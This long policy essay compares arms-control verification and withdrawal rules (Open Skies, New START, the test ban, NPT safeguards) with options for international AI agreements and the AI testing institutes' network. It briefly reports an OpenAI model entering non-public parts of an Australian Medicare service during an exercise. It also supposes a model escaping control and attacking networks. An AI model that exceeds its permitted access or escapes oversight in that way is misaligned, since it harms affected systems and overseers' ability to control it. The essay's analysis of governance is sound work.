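The treaty still has a full set of institutions. OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* describes a body that meets monthly in Vienna, decides by consensus and reviews the flight quotas each year. The remaining members have carried on despite a legal doubt about whether the treaty is still in force. According to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, it could enter into force only after ratification by every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year, including the United States and Russia. Under the exception that Villiger proposes for treaties that needed a particular state in order to start, one could argue that the treaty ended when those two left.

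The remaining members of the Open Skies Treaty have much less to observe. Almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and Canada made more than half of its flights there. NATO members do not fly over each other, and 28 of the 32 remaining members are now in NATO. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Ukraine is at war, and Belarus has no observation aircraft and almost no military contact with the others. That leaves Bosnia and Georgia, neither of which is a military threat to NATO.

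BelTA's *MFA* (2025), a report from the Belarusian state news agency, quotes a diplomat who said that the two exits had cut the treaty's territory by 80%, which seems too high. Russia and the United States cover about 27 million square kilometres and the remaining members about 16 million, most of it Canada, so the loss is closer to 62%. No member joined to inspect the Canadian Arctic, however, so the loss of useful territory is probably greater than either figure.

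The members agreed on new flight quotas within five months of the American notice of withdrawal, but at the end of 2021 they still had none for 2022. Belarus neither made nor received flights that year. In October 2025, at the review conference the treaty requires every five years, the eight Nordic and Baltic members looked ahead to "full implementation" only after Russia's war against Ukraine ends (Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna, *OSCC Review Conference*, 2025). The conference ended without an agreed document because Belarus objected.

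Belarus also presents the problem Russia complained about, but in reverse. It is a close ally of Russia, now a former member, and any pictures it took of Poland or Lithuania could end up in Moscow. Russia had offered to lend it aircraft and sensors if it stayed in the treaty. When Belarus asked Germany and Romania about leasing a plane, both said that the military and political situation made any discussion impossible. They may well have been worried that Russia would get the pictures.

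There is a reasonable case for keeping the treaty anyway. Monthly meetings cost little, and if relations with Russia improved, starting with existing rules and certified aircraft would be much quicker than negotiating a new treaty. Some supporters have suggested using the flights for environmental monitoring or disaster relief, and Germany used its new Open Skies aircraft to photograph flood damage in 2021, though outside the treaty. These uses are sensible, but they do not require a treaty under which rival armies inspect each other. The Belarusian diplomat said openly that Belarus was not staying in the treaty for any benefit to itself.

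### Why nothing remained of New START

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had only two members. By the time Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, they had carried out 328 on-site inspections. They had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, an average of five or six a day for twelve years, about events such as a missile leaving its base for repairs.

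The suspension ended nearly all of this exchange. Russia promised to keep announcing missile launches in advance, because a 1988 agreement that didn't depend on New START required it.

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021, so in February 2026 they could keep its limits only by making a new agreement. Russia offered to keep observing them for one year, and in return Putin wanted talks to cover American missile defences and the British and French arsenals, according to the German Federal Government's annual arms control report, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was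 under way when the six months ended, and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on the subject. It contains no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi Jinping did, however, leave out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts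 before it negotiates.

Open Skies could survive the withdrawal of its largest members because its obligations ran between many pairs of countries. Its 34 members formed 561 pairs that could inspect each other, and the remaining 32 still form 496. New START had only one pair, and when one of two members stops taking part, the other has nobody to inspect and no obligations to anyone. It can keep respecting the limits, but only as a national policy that it may change at any time. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have the same weakness. The two governments could reduce it by paying an outside body to keep the data and the trained inspectors for a later agreement, but that body would have no right to enter either country in the meantime.

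### Whether satellites make the loss small

Satellites replace much of what the Open Skies flights provided. Commercial satellites often take pictures at least as good as those from the treaty's aircraft, and they pass overhead far more often than a plane that visits a few times a year. In late 2021, while Russia was still formally a member, the public learned of its military build-up around Ukraine largely from commercial satellite images.

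Satellites follow fixed orbits, clouds can block their cameras, and most treaty members own few or none. Countries that buy satellite images can also become dependent on a member that left. In March 2025, the United States briefly cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying. Images from a treaty flight are harder to dispute, because the country being photographed gets its own copy and approved the camera beforehand. This helps governments that want to confront an offender in public without revealing what their spy satellites can do. Small members lost more than the large powers, which could see most of what the flights showed by other means.

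Satellites are a much poorer substitute for New START's inspections. They can count missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors could check on a missile of their choice. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and both have missiles that can carry more warheads than they normally do. In July 2026 Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that the United States had confirmed it was ready to use this spare capacity, although it was not yet talking of increasing its warheads (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). If either country added warheads to existing missiles, the other's satellites would probably not detect the change.

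### Passing AI safety data to a former member

If the United States left an AI agreement while Britain and China stayed, China might hesitate to share an evaluation of a Chinese model with the other members, because Britain could pass it to Washington. Britain would find it hard to promise not to, for much the same reasons as the European members of Open Skies did.

Members should agree on a rule about sharing data with former members before anyone leaves. Russia asked for a guarantee that members would not share flight data with the United States after the United States had announced its withdrawal, so agreeing meant taking sides against an ally. A rule in the original text would apply to whichever country left, and governments with intelligence-sharing arrangements could say at the start which parts they could not accept.

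A ban on all onward sharing would go too far. A photograph of a Russian base is mainly useful to Russia's rivals, but a warning that a common safeguard fails can protect anyone who uses that safeguard. If the United States left, most of the world's AI hardware would be outside the agreement, and everyone would be safer if developers there got the warning. Members could send every country, including former members, short incident warnings with enough detail to fix the fault. Full evaluations are more sensitive, since they may show how to get around a model's safeguards or how well it can break into computer networks. Members could share these only with the consent of the country whose developer was tested.

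Such a rule would be hard to enforce. A secretariat could let officials read full evaluations only on its own computers, but it could not stop them from telling an ally what they had read. Members would have to decide what to submit assuming that some of it will leak. The departing member would still have every evaluation it had received, so the agreement would need a survival clause to keep that member bound by confidentiality.

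The agreement could also offer a former member full evaluations in return for equally detailed evaluations of its own models. This would address the complaint that a country can leave and still see everyone else's data through its allies. The offer might not appeal to a government that expects its allies to share the important parts anyway.

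## Nuclear monitoring that does not depend on treaty membership

When Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, the remaining members lost the right to fly over it. Some nuclear monitoring, by contrast, does not depend on treaty membership. A worldwide sensor network can detect a nuclear test in a country that never signed the test ban. Some inspections by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, are tied to a particular reactor or shipment of uranium, so they can continue after a country leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

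### A test ban that 44 countries can block

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it, but it takes effect only 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these states took part in the negotiations of 1994–1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The rule ensured that the ban would start with nearly every country that might build a bomb, but it also allowed any one of the 44 to block it.

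Nine of the states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can take effect have not ratified it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and some of the other holdouts have linked their decision to the American one. Even if the United States ratified and several others followed, North Korea alone could keep the treaty from taking effect.

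A state can leave the treaty by giving six months' notice and explaining the "extraordinary events" behind its decision, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). As with the TPP, the exit clause applies only once the treaty is in force.

### Thirty years of preparation

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996. The verification system must be working on the day the treaty takes effect, so the commission had to build it in advance. The commission, usually called the CTBTO after the organisation it is meant to become, now has 325 staff in Vienna and an annual budget of about $139 million.

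The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network will eventually have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories had been certified. Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data almost immediately to Vienna, where analysts process it and make it available to every signatory, including those that have not ratified the treaty.

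Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (NUS Centre for International Law, 1996), host states own and operate the stations, and the organisation pays most of the costs. The main exception is a group of auxiliary seismic stations, whose hosts must pay for routine operation. Some developing countries have struggled to do so, and the European Union and a few governments have helped them. Only 42 of the 89 host states have a formal agreement with the commission in force, so the network depends heavily on voluntary cooperation. Twenty-two states have also signed agreements to use the network's data for tsunami warnings, which gives them a reason to support it even if the treaty never takes effect.

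Funding is the weakest part of the monitoring system. Russia and China paid their 2025 dues in full, but the United States, the largest contributor, paid only part of its share, according to the year-end edition of CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The US shortfall probably explains much of the fall in the collection rate, from about 95% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. The CTBTO list for 23 August 2026 shows partial payments from Russia and China for that year and none from the United States.

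A country that falls behind on its dues still receives the CTBTO's monitoring data. When the United States was in arrears in 2007, American officials pointed out that it would keep receiving the data as a signatory, according to The Washington Times (2007). Others in the government warned that the arrears barred Americans from jobs at the CTBTO, and that only the CTBTO could put stations in places such as China and Iran. Free access weakens the incentive to pay, but it also gives a reluctant government less reason to leave. The United States still hosts stations and supplies software, and in 2025 the CTBTO finished renovating American stations on Guam and Wake Island.

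### Detecting tests in a country outside the treaty

North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no stations, but the network detected all six of its declared nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, because seismic waves cross borders. Seismic data can show that an explosion took place and roughly how large it was, but proving that it was nuclear requires radioactive traces. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with it. Such traces are less dependable evidence than seismic data because an underground test may release too little gas for any station to detect.

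The network can identify explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, according to CTBTO (2026). A country that kept its tests well below that size might escape identification.

North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The test ban may have contributed to other countries' restraint, but those with the most weapons also had decades of earlier test data and could rely on computer simulations. The monitoring network at least makes it hard for any of them to hide a large test, so a government considering one has to expect a public reaction.

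### Russia's withdrawal of its ratification

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify. Russia said in its notice (United Nations, *Russian Federation*, 2023) that it would remain a signatory and keep taking part in the preparatory commission. Its parliament had repealed only the article of Russian law that ratified the treaty and kept the provisions on cooperation with the monitoring system, according to ICAN's *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*.

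Russia also promised to keep operating all its stations and sharing their data, as the commission's head noted in CTBTO's *Statement by Dr Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary*. It appears to have kept that promise. In 2025 the commission trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow, and was working on renovating stations at Norilsk, Peleduy and Bilibino. Floyd told Kommersant in November 2026 that Russian experts were taking part in the commission's latest inspection exercise. This does not prove that every station sent data without a break, but neither side would have much reason to train operators or replace equipment at stations that had stopped reporting.

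The worst known interruption came while Russia was still a ratifying state. After an explosion at a missile-testing site in August 2019, five Russian radionuclide stations went offline. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reports that Moscow first blamed a communications fault, then described data sharing as "completely voluntary". Two of the stations were back online within about two weeks. Outside experts suspected that Russia had switched the stations off to hide what had exploded. Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 does not seem to have caused another gap, so its interest in concealing a particular event probably mattered more than its treaty status.

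A single host can do only limited damage in this way, because stations in other countries may detect the same event. The pattern of missing stations can also be informative, as in 2019, when the missing stations were those most likely to have been in the path of the radioactive cloud.

### What sensors cannot settle

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A US official gave the exact time and a seismic magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China responded by urging Washington to recommit to a moratorium on testing.

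The network had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, near the time and place in question. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and CTBTO (2026) concluded that its data could not establish their cause with confidence, so the data neither confirmed the accusation nor cleared China.

An on-site inspection could help resolve such a dispute. A team would search the area for disturbed ground, radioactive gas and other signs of an explosion. Under the treaty, any party could request an inspection, which would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approved. But the council will not exist until the treaty takes effect, and no country has to admit inspectors before then. The treaty's formal process for asking a government to explain a suspicious event is also unavailable until then.

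The commission can rehearse inspections but cannot carry them out. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts rehearsed one in Namibia with 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It was the third such exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The exercises keep skills and equipment ready, but the commission could not send the team to inspect a site in China.

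An AI agreement could copy part of this arrangement by letting a preparatory body build the monitoring system before ratification. The body could estimate the capacity of large data centres from outside, including those in countries that refused to join. But training a model produces nothing like a seismic wave, so an AI agreement would need inspections sooner than a test ban does.

### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

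Inspections of civilian nuclear programmes depend on a different treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. These safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, like the exit clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events. This gives the Council time to respond before the exit takes effect, though a permanent member can veto action.

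North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites. On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and bias at the IAEA. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

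That arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it revived its 1993 notice of withdrawal, which it had suspended with one day left to run, and claimed that its exit would take effect the next day. Other governments could reply that a new withdrawal required a new three-month notice, which would have moved the date to April. The parties to the NPT have never formally settled whether North Korea is still one of them. A drafter could avoid the problem by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that the state must give a new one to withdraw.

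A full notice period would probably have changed little. Inspectors had already left, and the Security Council discussed the case in April 2003 without acting. North Korea extracted plutonium from spent fuel that the IAEA had kept under seal and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

### Inspections that follow the goods

The NPT requires comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, wherever it came from. These safeguards can end when a country leaves the treaty, because the standard agreement remains in force only while the country is a party. Iran's safeguards agreement kept inspectors at its declared sites after it abandoned the extra monitoring in the 2015 deal, but Iran could end the agreement by leaving the NPT.

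Item-specific safeguards cover only particular facilities, equipment or material, usually because a foreign supplier made inspections a condition of the sale. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have accepted them on some of their facilities. The safeguards also cover what the supplied items produce, so plutonium made in a supplied reactor is covered even if the country mined the uranium itself.

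In India, whether a reactor was inspected depended on the terms on which it was supplied. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use but without IAEA inspections. India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called peaceful. The United States supplied two power reactors at Tarapur under a 1963 agreement that came to include IAEA safeguards. The United States later stopped supplying fuel, but the inspections continued.

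When the thirty-year Tarapur agreement expired in 1993, India argued that its duty to accept inspections had expired too, although it then agreed to new safeguards. In the 1970s, the IAEA had begun tying the length of new agreements to the use of the supplied items and the material made with them, instead of a fixed number of years. An AI agreement that attached monitoring to hardware would need the same rule.

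Item-specific safeguards would not have stopped North Korea. North Korea itself built the reactor that produced its plutonium, so no supplier could attach conditions to it. A separate Soviet-supplied research reactor had been under item-specific safeguards since 1977. Those safeguards were suspended while the comprehensive agreement applied and should legally have resumed afterwards. But inspectors needed North Korea's permission to enter in either case, and it has admitted none since 2009.

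### Demanding a reactor back

Suppliers can also reserve the right to take their goods back. Since 1978, US law has required most new civil nuclear cooperation agreements to let the United States demand the return of material and equipment if the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The right also covers plutonium made with the supplied items. The buyer must also guarantee that safeguards will continue for as long as it has the items, even if the cooperation agreement ends.

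The continuing safeguards are probably more useful than the right of return. A reactor that has run for years is radioactive and built into its site, and a supplier could not remove it without the owner's help. The United States appears never to have used the right, but the right could still strengthen the case for sanctions, since a state that refused to return the goods would be breaking a promise that did not depend on NPT membership. The threat to stop fuel deliveries is easier to carry out, though another supplier may provide the fuel instead, as France did at Tarapur.

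Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, went further. He proposed that the Security Council decide in advance that if a state left the NPT after the IAEA found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, its nuclear material and facilities would stay under safeguards that it could not end. Agreeing on this rule before a crisis would be easier than imposing it on a permanent member's ally during one.

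The Council adopted a much weaker version in Resolution 1887 of 2009, which encouraged, but did not require, suppliers to make continued safeguards and a right of return conditions of their exports. Many countries without nuclear weapons have resisted tighter rules on leaving the NPT. They argue that they have already accepted most of its burdens, while the nuclear powers have not disarmed as they promised. Governments that had agreed to limit their AI development could make a similar complaint if the leading AI states asked them to give up the right to leave.

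### Monitoring duties attached to exported chips

Some draft AI treaties would make chip monitoring a duty of membership, but exporters could instead write it into the contract of sale. Suppose an American company sold 50,000 advanced chips to a data centre in another country. The contract could require the buyer to report where the chips were, let independent inspectors count them and impose the same terms on anyone who bought them second-hand. These duties would last as long as the chips worked, even if the buyer's government left an AI agreement.

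A contract between companies would be weaker than nuclear safeguards, which rest on an agreement between a government and the IAEA. The seller might overlook violations to keep a good customer, and the buyer's government might forbid the buyer to admit inspectors. The exporting and importing governments should therefore both approve the terms, and an independent inspectorate should have the right to enforce them, although no contract would cover smuggled chips.

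The method also constrains buyers, and the largest member of an AI agreement is likely to be the main seller. If the United States left, American-designed chips abroad could remain under inspection while those in American data centres did not. In principle, Taiwan could attach conditions to the chips it manufactures for American companies, and the Netherlands could do the same for the machines that print them. But both rely on the United States for their security, so they would find it hard to insist on those conditions.

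Chips also lose their value much faster than nuclear goods. A power reactor can run for forty years or more, and plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers after five or six years. The right to take back old chips would soon be worth little, but the seller could refuse to supply the new ones the buyer would regularly need. That leverage would last only until the buyer found another source or its own industry caught up.

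Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material because it can be copied. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a kilogram in a sealed store cannot also be in a weapon. But a developer could train a model on monitored chips and then copy it to unmonitored ones in another country within hours. Taking back the chips would leave the developer with the model, and inspectors would have no way to find the copies even if a contract extended monitoring to every model trained on those chips. Inspectors would therefore need to detect a prohibited training run before it finished.

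## Government cooperation on AI safety after the change in United States policy

Governments have no inspection body that could catch a forbidden training run before it finished. The closest they have is a network of public institutes that test AI models and compare their methods. The United States launched this network in November 2024, two months before Donald Trump returned to office and changed American AI policy, and the country has remained a member. The network is based on a mission statement instead of a treaty, so the United States had no obligations to withdraw from and could simply change what it sought from the network.

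### The launch in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*

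The members had already run a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test, which covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often the model made things up when answering from a supplied text. It did not cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a weapon. The main lesson was that small differences in testing method could change the results.

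Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The largest first-year pledge was $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. But the donors were funding their own research programmes rather than paying dues to the network, so the United States could not damage the network's budget by leaving, the way it damaged the WHO's.

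### New names for the institutes

In February 2025 Britain became the first to drop the word "safety" when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. CAISI arranges voluntary tests with AI companies, looks for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and assesses foreign models. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI represents the United States in the network, so the American representative has instructions to resist some of what other members might want.

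The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and all ten members stayed.

The United States still contributes technical work. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. The guide builds on several publications, "most notably" a NIST document on testing language models. If CAISI stopped attending, the other members could still use the NIST document, which is public, but they would lose the help of the people who wrote it. That loss would matter more as models changed and the guidance became outdated.

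### What the members still do together

Technical exchange has continued without an obvious break. In July 2025, a month after the American institute changed its name, the network published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents. Members met again in San Diego that December and in Seoul the following July.

Members have also agreed on more about testing than they had in 2024. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members accepted after San Diego. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. The July guide turns some of these points into instructions for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks and model settings, score answers, and get a model to perform as well as it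 can (elicitation).

These details can change a result substantially. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a test computer on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20%, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). If an agreement banned models that scored above 50%, only the second institute would report a violation, even though both tested the model correctly. Governments would need to settle these details before they could enforce any limit on what models can do, and the network is doing some of that work now.

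The members left five questions open in San Diego and have since published papers on three. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI product instead of the model alone. France's institute wrote about what to test first when time and money are short. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold test material on weapons and cyberattacks, along with methods for getting around safeguards.

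The change in American policy did not reduce the network's access to unreleased models, because that access was never arranged through the network. The American and British institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024 under voluntary arrangements with the companies. The network's founding documents did not give Kenya or Canada the same access, and its first joint test used a model that was already public. Each institute's access still depends on the consent of each company.

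The network also offers little help when something goes wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Australia and the United States both belong to the network, but its published guidance covers how to test models and would not have brought the warning sooner.

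### Whether the refocusing saved the network or emptied it

The argument that moving from "safety" to measurement saved the network starts from American politics. The new administration disliked the language of AI safety and distrusted international rules. A network of "safety institutes" with an American chair would have been an easy target, while one that works on measurement is useful even to a government that only wants its companies' products to sell abroad. The United States stayed, and the guide that followed used its work. If it had left, the remaining nine members would have been writing test methods for models that mostly come from a country outside the group.

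This argument depends on a guess about what the United States would otherwise have done. The British announcement attributes the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and mentions no American threat to leave. Britain had also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months before the United States did, so the new name was not simply a concession to Washington.

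Critics can point out that the members agree on less than they once did. The 2024 mission statement set the goal of a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". By the end of 2025, the open questions included whether an evaluation should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. A group can become very good at measuring AI systems without ever saying which results are cause for concern. The group's statements now put more weight on trust and adoption, and the British minister who announced its new name spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress".

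The critics are right about the drift, but they may be giving the original network too much credit. Its 2024 statement on risk assessment called for assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, and a government could accept all six criteria without restricting any model. The network's first joint test also avoided dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the network lost a stated purpose, and possibly the chance to grow into something stricter, but it lost no power to compel developers. On balance, the refocusing probably protected useful technical work that would be hard to restart. A joint finding that a named frontier model had a dangerous capability, published over its developer's objections, would be clearer evidence that the network still deals with safety.

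### Declarations with and without an American signature

Governments have also signed declarations at AI summits and other meetings. None is binding, but they record which norms each government was willing to endorse in public.

| Declaration | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
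| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| G20 in Johannesburg, November 2025 | Refused | Joined | Joined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation of AI, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The two refusals should therefore not both be counted as rejections of safety commitments. The American signature in New Delhi should not be counted as a return to the earlier policy either, since that declaration was voluntary and required little of its signatories.

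The G20 declaration is the clearest case of other governments going ahead without the United States. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit and declined to join the declaration, partly because of concerns about the South African hosts, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The others adopted the declaration, which calls for AI that is "human-centered" and "development-oriented" and supports better data governance and help for countries with little digital infrastructure.

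In the Atlantic Council's analysis, Konstantinos Komaitis argues that such norms tend to last and that the United States may later have to follow rules it did not help to write. That could happen with data standards, which companies must meet to sell in foreign markets. It seems less likely with frontier AI safety, which was not the main subject in Johannesburg. Countries can improve their own data governance without American help, but agreeing on a text about AI safety would not by itself make an American laboratory safer.

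The norm that weakened most was probably the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Later summits gave more attention to inclusion, development and economic benefits. American policy can explain only part of this shift, since the hosts chose those themes and the shift is just as visible in the Paris text, which the United States refused to sign.

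### The dialogue and incident channel with China

As the United States lost interest in multilateral declarations, it began to talk to China about AI directly. The two governments had already held talks in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of how it was staffed. One result that outlasted the channel was the affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

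The next official talks took more than two years to arrange. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they formally established the dialogue and added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel in their own statements, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while China's foreign ministry calls them the "AI Dialogue".

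*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. By contrast, New START's two members could exchange thousands of notifications because the treaty listed the events that each had to report. The staffing gap is also worrying because the new channel may not last if, like the Geneva talks, it depends on a few officials close to the leaders in office.

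Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected more from the November meetings. He said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the plan did not list that subject.

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump promised not to allow strong regulation of AI.

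Bessent gave a more definite account the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. The two countries may have agreed on everything Bessent described, but so far only the United States has said so.

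No public account of the September or November agreements describes any verification. Each government chooses what to send through the incident channel, so it could hide an accident by saying nothing. If officials exchange testing methods, each side will learn how the other could test its models, but not whether it does so or what it finds. The promise about military decisions would be even harder to check, because a missile launched after an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one launched by software. Inspectors would need access to command systems, which neither military is likely to offer.

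A channel without verification can still be useful. ThePrint quotes Samm Sacks of New America, a US policy think tank, who expected limited results but called shared incident monitoring an important starting point. Both governments have a reason to send an honest warning if, say, an American model escapes its developer's control and starts attacking Chinese networks, because silence could lead to retaliation. The channel is least useful for slow or embarrassing problems, which the government that knows about them would rather keep quiet. Like New START, it is also weak because it has only two members.

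The United States has kept this cooperation separate from any wider system of rules. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Both countries can therefore talk about accidents without agreeing to slow down.

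### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 for something broader. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the government would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
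- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The government has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This could help network members with little testing capacity, although companies would still decide which unreleased models a foreign institute could see.

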